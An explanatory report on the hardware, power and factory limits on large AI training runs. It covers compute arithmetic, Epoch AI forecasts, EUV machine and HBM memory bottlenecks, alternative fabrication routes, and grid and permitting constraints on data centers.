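# New hardware, storage and locations for AI computing, and what limits their use in training large models

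## What a large training run needs from hardware

AI computing hardware consists of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, the memory that supplies them with data, the networks that connect them, and the buildings, cooling and power supply around them. The computing power it provides, called "compute", is measured as a rate, in operations per second, or as a total for a whole job. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Almost all compute today comes from digital silicon chips in data centers on land.

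Companies and researchers have proposed other ways to supply what a large training run needs, including data centers in orbit or under the sea, processors that calculate with light, and archives that hold data in DNA or glass. How much any of these would help depends on what is scarce, and experts disagree about that. Some point to the factories that make chips and memory, others to electricity and permission to build.

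Compute is used mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it. A large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training demands more of hardware because tens of thousands of chips have to work on a single calculation at the same time.

### The training cycle

A language model learns by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training run then repeats one cycle many times.

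The cycle begins when machines read a batch of tokens from storage and divide it among the chips. The chips run the tokens through the model, mostly by multiplying large matrices, and produce a prediction for each next token. The loss measures the gap between these predictions and the real text. The chips then work backward through the same layers to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. Groups of chips process different text and so produce different gradients, which they must exchange and average before the run can continue, a step called gradient synchronization. An update rule then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next cycle starts from the new values. The system also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, because chips and cables fail often in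 a cluster of this size and the run needs a point to restart from.

This first stage is pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Attempting the tasks is inference, so this stage involves both inference and training.

### How much arithmetic, and how much power

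A simple rule gives the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations, because the chips calculate gradients both for the parameters and for the signals between layers, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those are counted. This count leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, and the omission matters more when the texts are very long.

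Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, illustrates the rule. It has 405 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies about 16 trillion tokens of training data. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for 72 days. Each chip therefore sustained about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 40 percent of its peak of 10^15 at 16-bit precision. The chips lose much of the remaining capacity while waiting for memory, the network or a restart.

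Now take a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at the same sustained speed:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch estimates a peak of 1,700 watts per H100 when its share of processors, networking, cooling and power distribution is included. At that rate the cluster needs 170 megawatts, roughly what 145,000 American households use on average. Running at full power for 29 days, it would consume about 118 gigawatt-hours.

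Developers can relax two of these requirements, training time and numerical precision. A developer with a tenth of the chips could train for 290 days, though Epoch doubts that runs will last more than a year, because better methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. Lowering precision to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak speed to 2 × 10^15 operations per second. But training makes many tiny adjustments to a model, and rounding can erase them, so developers cannot reduce precision indefinitely.

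### How fast supply is growing

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have set a record in 2024 but is now a small part of the world's AI compute. Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In January it had just over 15 million, which required more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

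Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was growing roughly sixfold a year. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Single sites have grown even faster. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. It went from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Papillion to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. If every chip at Prometheus worked on one job as efficiently as Meta's cluster did in 2024, the 29-day run above would take less than four days. Epoch projects that another Meta site, Hyperion, will reach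 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

### The 2024 forecast

In 2024, when training runs were growing about fourfold a year, Epoch published the best-known analysis of whether that growth could continue. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, about the same leap as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch examined four limits and estimated the largest run each would allow.

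| Limit | Epoch's estimate for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many US sites together | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | unavoidable delays within each cycle | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

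Latency limits how much training a run can do in a given number of months. A model's layers must be computed one after another, so each training cycle takes a minimum amount of time however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of cycles needed, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens improve the model little.

Epoch expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second, with memory and packaging as the bottlenecks in chip production. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three, for a combined factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or some 6 gigawatts.

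Construction has so far matched or exceeded these assumptions. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle already has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, so it reached the bottom of the range for 2030 about four years early. In 2024 Epoch thought American data centers might have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. The chip estimate also looks attainable. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5 times a year from its May 2026 level, it would pass a billion H100-equivalents before the end of 2030, and Epoch's central case of 100 million for one run would take less than a tenth of them. That extrapolation spans more than four years and assumes that factories and power grids can keep pace.

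New Carlisle shows no sign of a fourfold gain in efficiency by 2030. It has 1.1 gigawatts for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,600 watts each, only slightly below the 2024 figure of 1,700. This is one site with its own choice of chips, so it proves little about the industry.

Training runs are further from the target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest that Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but companies disclose little about training, and larger runs may exist. Reaching the target from Grok 4's level means a 400-fold increase, which would take growth of about 4.5 times a year from now to the end of 2030. Epoch's measured trend since 2020 is about five times a year, so the forecast is still possible, though the reason to want such a run has changed.

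### Better methods instead of bigger runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has been the main source of capability gains in recent years, and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also said that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

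This is surprising even by Anthropic's earlier expectations. In 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the new figure covers the later training stages as well as pretraining. "Most" still allows exceptions, and a reply in the same discussion noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

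*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Growth in chip supply did not accelerate nearly as much, so better methods or data probably account for much of the change. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and progress on other text may differ. Reinforcement learning also produces gains that pretraining loss does not measure. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

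Anthropic's spending suggests that hardware still matters. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 10^26 run above would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending, so the final training run is now a small part of what the company spends.

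Some compute goes to research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until somebody has tested it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times the labor with no additional compute yields only about 3.5 times the progress. The exponents are a modeling choice, but adding labor alone has diminishing returns in any model in which ideas need testing. Some improvements also help much only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up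 numbers, supposing that the mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10^25 four times as efficient. A laboratory with only small clusters could discard such a method.

Inference takes another large share, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Large training runs remain useful as algorithms improve, because a method that gets more from 10^26 operations may get even more from 10^27. A competitor with the hardware therefore has a strong reason to try the larger run.

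### Four tests for a new technology

Any proposal to expand the supply of compute has to answer four questions.

1. Does it relieve the limit that binds? Unlimited electricity adds no compute if there are no more chips to plug in, and a warehouse of chips is idle without a power connection.

2. Can manufacturers produce it in volume, in time? If new supply went on doubling every nine months, conventional hardware would arrive at about a hundred times today's rate in five years. A prototype that needs those five years to reach the market has to matter at that scale.

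3. Does it meet the precision and communication needs of training? The hardware must keep small adjustments from vanishing in rounding, and must exchange gradients fast enough that the chips do not stand idle. A device that fails here may still be good for inference, and could free ordinary chips for training.

4. What does it cost in total? The sum includes the processors, the network, the structure that houses them, repairs and idle time. In 2024 Epoch expected the infrastructure to power a training cluster to cost about 40 percent as much as its processors by 2030. On that estimate, a site where this infrastructure cost nothing would save less than a third of the two items combined, and any extra expense of building there would come out of that saving.

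## The view that chip and memory factories set the limit

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast ranked electricity ahead of chip production as the first limit on large training runs. Some analysts now put chip production first. They argue that a developer with enough money can find power within a year or two, whereas processor and memory factories take longer to build and depend on suppliers that have no competitors. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centers, made the fullest case for this view in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides some of the best supporting data.

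### How an AI processor comes together

A finished AI processor contains logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and memory chips, which store the numbers. Only four companies make the main parts for the leading American designs.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic chips. It builds many identical chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, in a factory called a fab. Each generation of the process has a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means smaller transistors, so more fit on a chip. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the advanced generations, according to Epoch AI.

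SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, so that they can send data to a processor quickly. Each gigabyte of HBM for an AI processor uses as much wafer space as three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for phones.

TSMC then joins the logic to the HBM in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a processor ships and packages it about eight weeks before. A designer that runs short of memory at the packaging stage has logic chips it cannot finish.

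Logic and memory makers both rely on the Dutch company ASML. It is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer.

### Patel's calculation

Patel expects these machines to become the tightest limit around 2028 or 2029, and he estimates how much AI hardware they could support.

A fab builds a chip layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it from a stencil called a mask, and adds or removes material along the pattern. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 of these rounds, about 20 of which need EUV light.

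One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation due in late 2026, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The 3 nm wafers alone need:

55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million exposures

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five exposures for each of them. An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time:

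75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of chips produced in a year. He then counts the machines. Fabs already had 250 to 300 at the start of 2026, and he expected ASML to deliver about 70 that year, 80 the next and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of chips a year

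These gigawatts cover only what the servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 30 percent.

ASML cannot build its machines fast enough to meet demand, even if AI companies pay more. The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center costs about $50 billion, so the companies could afford to pay several times the price.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants about 52 gigawatts a year by then, a quarter of the 200-gigawatt ceiling. But growth at recent rates would reach the ceiling quickly. Patel put current additions at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year, so they could grow seven to ten times before reaching it. If the compute that chipmakers add each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would grow 39 times between 2026 and 2030. Chips would then have to deliver four to six times as much compute per watt for additions to stay under the ceiling.

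### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 200 gigawatts is too high. It counts every EUV machine as working only for AI, but phones, personal computers and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. It also includes a full year of production from machines delivered in 2030, although they need months of assembly and testing at the fab, and it uses the new machines' speed for the oldest ones, which are slower.

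Other omissions make it too low. ASML is expanding faster than Patel assumed. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 that year. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 a year, two years ahead of Patel's schedule. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October the company was looking for ways to expand further in 2028.

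Even a large increase in new deliveries would raise the 2030 total only modestly, because many of the machines that will be running then are already in place. If we start from the middle of Patel's range for existing machines and hold deliveries at 110 a year after 2028, the 2030 total would be about 755 machines, or 215 gigawatts. If deliveries instead kept growing 30 percent a year, it would be about 860 machines, or 245 gigawatts.

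The speed of each machine matters more. Patel deliberately held it constant, but he also noted that ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which shortens each exposure. If the average machine in 2030 were 50 percent faster, the ceiling would rise to 300 gigawatts with no extra machines.

Gigawatts are also only an indirect measure of compute. AI chips now draw about one watt per square millimeter, and Patel suggests that doubling that might yield only 20 percent more performance. The same wafers would then support up to twice as many gigawatts of chips but only 1.2 times the compute. The calculation is a rough estimate, and the true ceiling could plausibly be half or twice as high.

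### What ran short in 2024 and 2025

The shortages so far have been in other parts of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. It puts their share of advanced logic at about 11 percent for 2024 and 2025 together, and their share of packaging at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC had added capacity.

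Epoch AI estimates these shares from chip sales. It multiplies the number of each type of chip by the logic, memory and packaging that one chip needs, allows for defective parts and unsold stock, and divides by its estimate of world supply. Companies publish few of these numbers, so the shares are approximate, and Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

Packaging was in shortest supply from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC quickly expanded its packaging capacity, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a mid-2026 note from the consultancy Cortex Advisory, cites an estimate of 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, with the shortfall shrinking from about 20 percent to 10 percent over the year.

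By then memory had become the main problem. Newer chips needed more of it, with Nvidia's B300 carrying 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025 the four designers used nearly all the world's HBM, even though American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled it in late 2024. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. By the end of 2025 HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and that large customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

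Cortex Advisory argues that capacity is no longer the deciding factor, because HBM makers must first get Nvidia to certify their product. In June 2026 Nvidia certified all three makers for its Rubin chips, but early estimates put SK Hynix's share of the orders at 60 to 70 percent. Certification affects which company gets the business, but it explains much less of the total shortage, since a supplier that Nvidia turns away can sell HBM to other chip designers or make ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce.

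### How much room is left in logic

AI's small share of advanced logic wafers seems to weaken Patel's argument. If AI took only 12 percent of them, AI chip designers could get more by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for new fabs. Epoch calls logic the less binding constraint for those two years. Patel says this option is nearly exhausted because Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer.

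The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Epoch puts the world's supply of advanced wafers in its 2025 window at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so the AI share was about 400,000. At Patel's rate of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for six or seven gigawatts. His 2026 figure of 20 to 30 gigawatts would take 1.2 to 1.8 million wafers, between a third and somewhat over half of the same supply. If these rough figures are right, most of the slack disappears within about two years. Even if every wafer went to AI, 2025's supply would support only 52 to 57 gigawatts. Reaching 200 gigawatts would require nearly four times as many wafers.

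Competition within the newest generation is sharper than the average suggests. Rubin moves Nvidia's processors to 3 nm, the process Google and Amazon also use for theirs. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to hold around 70 percent of 3 nm capacity by 2027. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. He inferred this from supply-chain data, and his account includes no confirmation from either company.

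Rental prices also point to a shortage of working compute. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Its rent should have dropped toward $1 by 2026 as newer chips offered more performance for the money, but Patel has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. We can't tell from the rent whether chips or electricity are scarce, because it covers both.

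### The memory shortage in late 2026

Memory prices are better evidence, because memory needs no power connection until someone installs it. By March 2026 the price of DRAM for phones had roughly tripled to about $12 a gigabyte, adding about $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Patel also estimated that about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026 would go to memory. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such prices if they expected to leave the finished chips unplugged, though they order well ahead and could misjudge when their buildings will be ready.

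The effect on consumers has since grown. Phone shipments fell by a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 255 million, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC, which blames the cost of memory. On December 2, IDC forecast that shipments would fall 14 percent in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and another 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million. That would be the first year below a billion since 2012, as 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports. Long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders together take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash storage.

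IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7 percent more in 2026 and another 16.5 percent more in 2027. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, puts the 2027 average at $682, which implies about $455 in 2025. Part of the increase comes from cheap phones leaving the market. IDC now expects about 180 million low-priced phones in 2027, against 533 million in 2025, so the average would rise even if no model became more expensive.

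Patel was right that phone sales would fall, but he expected a deeper fall. In March SemiAnalysis thought they might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. On IDC's figures, phone makers are keeping more memory than that forecast implied, and AI companies could still outbid them for some of it. New supply will take longer. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and Epoch expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

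### Why factories respond slowly

Memory makers built almost no new fabs for three or four years because prices were low and, in 2023, they lost money. AI demand was growing by 2024, but by Patel's account it took about a year to affect prices, and the manufacturers took another three to six months to start construction. A memory fab takes about two years to build, so he expected no meaningful new space until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought an older fab in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing output at their existing sites. The industry is therefore short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, for 2026 and 2027. Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit only after that.

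Data centers take much less time to build than fabs. Amazon has built some in eight months. In 2025 Epoch AI put the usual lead time at one to two years for a data center, about two years for a major fab upgrade, and four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. Upgrades take that long partly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver equipment. Fabs are also harder to build. Their ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds, because a few stray particles can ruin a wafer.

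ASML has its own bottlenecks. An EUV machine has four main parts. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source. The source fires a laser three times at each falling tin droplet, and the last pulse makes the tin emit extreme ultraviolet light. Another plant, in Connecticut, makes the stage that carries the mask. The wafer stage comes from Europe, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times gravity and have to line up to within a nanometer or so.

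Each machine's optics have about 18 curved mirrors. Each mirror has many extremely thin coatings, and a flaw in any coating spoils the image. A hundred machines a year would need about 1,800 mirrors. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and says it takes too much specialized skill for the company to hire and train others quickly. ASML has said its supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers, and one late part can hold up a machine.

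ASML's own buildings seem to be less of a problem. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the company can expand without new clean rooms, which may explain why it could raise its plans so soon after Patel's estimate. Still, ASML warned in October that its planned supply would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Machines may therefore run short about a year earlier than Patel expected.

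Caution slows every company in the supply chain. AI developers expect enormous demand, but chip designers order somewhat less than the developers ask for, and each supplier further back reduces the forecast again. This is reasonable for companies that have lived through several gluts. A fab or a mirror workshop takes years to pay for itself, and if AI spending fell, the suppliers would be left with unused capacity. As Nordqvist points out, ASML's estimate of the shortfall rests on customers' forecasts, which they can still change. Some customers have shown interest in machines for 2029 and 2030, but that doesn't commit them to buy.

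### Possible ways around the limit

Engineers and companies are pursuing several ways to get more chips than Patel's calculation allows. The dates in the last three rows below are rough estimates based on his account of each approach's status in March 2026 and on how long earlier projects took.

| Approach | Status | Earliest plausible volume |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips from older fabs | Already possible; used in China | Now, if memory is available |
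| Faster EUV machines | ASML sells upgrades and newer models | Now, with larger gains by 2028 |
| DRAM with vertically stacked cells | In development | About 2030 or the early 2030s |
| X-ray or accelerator-based lithography | Companies developing light sources | Mid-2030s |
| Musk's Terafab | Announced plan | About 2030 or 2031 |
| Chinese EUV machines | In development | Early to mid-2030s |

**Older fabs.** TSMC and others have a lot of capacity at 7 nm, the generation of Nvidia's 2020 A100, and can make these chips without EUV. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the newer B100 performs only a little over three times as many. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, therefore suggested that reviving 7 nm production might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

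Dylan Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the gap. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Smaller transistors let one chip do more of the work, so less data has to cross the slow links. As evidence, he said that on some large models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform its earlier Hopper chips about 20-fold at the same response speed, although their arithmetic is only two or three times faster.

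This example partly weakens his argument. He says Hopper and Blackwell use the same process generation, so the 20-fold gain came from better design and networking. He accepts that a new 7 nm chip could have some of those improvements, and that companies may turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough. Memory is a bigger obstacle to using older fabs. A 7 nm processor also needs HBM, and a weaker chip may need more of it for the same output, so older fabs would not ease the shortage of HBM, the scarcest part today.

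**Faster EUV machines** are the most dependable option, because fabs can upgrade machines they already have. ASML's sales of service and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.49 billion in the first. A newer type, High NA, prints finer detail, so one exposure can replace several on a standard machine. Intel has qualified it for some layers of a high-volume product, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. The other machines in the fab have to keep up with any gain in speed, since a wafer spends most of its time in them.

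Memory makers also plan to stack DRAM cells vertically on the chip, as they already do in flash storage, so that each exposure would produce many more bits. That would make EUV much less of a limit for memory, but the fabs would need a large refit, with many more machines for depositing and etching material.

**New light sources.** Several companies want to replace the tin droplets with a particle accelerator, such as a free-electron laser, in which magnets make a beam of fast electrons give off light. An accelerator could produce extreme ultraviolet light or X-rays, whose shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Patel thought this could eventually disrupt the industry but saw a very low chance of anything simple and easy to scale by 2030. A fab would still need mirrors, stages and masks, and X-rays would require new ones. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to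 mass production, and a similar pace would put these machines in the mid-2030s at best.

**Terafab.** Elon Musk has said he wants to build a fab that produces a million wafers a month. No company has a fab that large, and its annual output of 12 million wafers would be more than three times Epoch's figure for advanced logic wafers worldwide. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two, but doubts he could quickly develop a manufacturing process like those TSMC, Intel and Samsung have refined over decades.

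Terafab would also need the same EUV machines as everybody else. If all its wafers were 3 nm logic with 20 EUV exposures each, it would need about 400 machines, or about six years of ASML's production at the 2026 rate. If they were all memory, with about five exposures each, it would need about 100. Either way, a new fab adds little once EUV machines are the limit, although it would help with the shortage of clean rooms in the next few years.

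**China's EUV program.** Chinese companies make 7 nm chips with older ASML machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the government is paying for domestic replacements. Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number a guess. He also expects it to have a small number of working EUV machines by then. If AI progress takes until 2035 to transform the economy, he thinks China could match or overtake the rest of the world in chip production. Much of that supply would probably go to Chinese developers, so it would do little to help an American company short of chips in 2029.

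Faster machines are therefore the most likely way to raise the limit before 2030, with older fabs as an expensive fallback. The other approaches could matter a great deal in the 2030s.

### What the limit means for orbit and the sea

A data center in orbit or under the sea uses processors from the same fabs as one on land, with the same HBM and packaging. While chips are scarce, sending them to new locations leaves fewer for data centers on land and doesn't increase the world's total compute. Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts of compute a year into space by 2028 or 2029. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would occupy about 350 machines, more than half of all those likely to exist at the end of either year.

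When factories limit the supply of chips, a new location adds compute only if it lets chips start work sooner or run better than they would on land. A processor with a useful life of five years loses a tenth of its potential output if testing, transport and installation take an extra six months. Patel counts this loss among his main objections to computing in orbit. The case for new locations is much stronger if finished chips would otherwise wait for electricity or a building permit, but Patel doubts they will have to wait because so many companies can make generators.

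## The view that electricity and permits set the limit

Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that the industry would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on" for lack of power, Fortune reported. He has built some of the largest AI data centers and knows the obstacles first-hand, but his company SpaceX would profit from the solution he prefers, data centers in orbit. Figures from grid operators and the experience of other developers support much of his account of the problem.

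### Musk's argument

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, Musk argued that chip output is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is almost flat. The United States uses about half a terawatt (500 gigawatts) on average, so a terawatt of AI would need twice as much electricity as the whole country uses now.

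He saw no quick source of electricity. A utility takes a year just to study a request for a large connection. A company can build its own gas plant, as xAI did, but turbine makers are sold out through 2030. Only three companies cast turbine blades and vanes, which take 12 to 18 months longer to get than the other parts. Solar panels face import tariffs of several hundred percent, and a large solar farm needs land and permits.

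Musk also thinks newcomers underestimate how much generation they need. A power plant has to supply the networking as well as the chips, meet the demand for cooling in the hottest hour of the year, and have spare generators for when others are under repair. In Memphis, he said, peak cooling adds 40 percent and the allowance for repairs another 20 to 25 percent. He puts the total at about a gigawatt for 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 3 kilowatts per chip.

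### How much power AI will need

Epoch AI worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, to forecast the power demand of single training runs. Epoch AI expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The forecast starts from training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year, and divides by two trends that reduce the power needed. Leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and Epoch expects runs to become 10 to 20 percent longer each year, which spreads the work over more time. With middle values:

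4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8 times as much power each year

Epoch's own range is 2.2 to 2.9. Epoch forecast only demand and did not model whether anyone could supply that much power. It also assumed that developers would keep enlarging their training runs, which is less certain since Kaplan's disclosure about the size of Anthropic's runs.

Individual sites are growing fast enough to host such runs. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record is now about one gigawatt, and at that pace it would reach 4 gigawatts in 20 months and 16 gigawatts in 40 months, early in 2030.

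The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Epoch and EPRI thought more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible by 2030, with over half of it in the United States. In its newest forecast, published in November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers of all kinds to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). That equals an average of 114 gigawatts. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) describes the forecast as a possible doubling of demand.

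SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's firm, expects far more demand than the IEA does. It forecasts that new American data centers will add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026, *US Grid Constraints*). If the additions grow smoothly, they will total about 235 gigawatts over the five years. Even though data centers rarely run at full capacity, that total is hard to reconcile with the IEA's worldwide average of 114 gigawatts. The power problem is much smaller on the IEA's figures than on SemiAnalysis's.

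### Queues and backlogs

Before a new power plant or large customer can connect, the grid operator studies how it would change the flow of electricity and which lines or substations would need upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that a data center can wait as long as seven years.

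Speculative requests inflate the queues. By April 2026, large customers in Texas had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Many of these requests come from developers with no customer or financing. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 gigawatts as phantom demand. The remaining 100 gigawatts would still more than double the state's peak.

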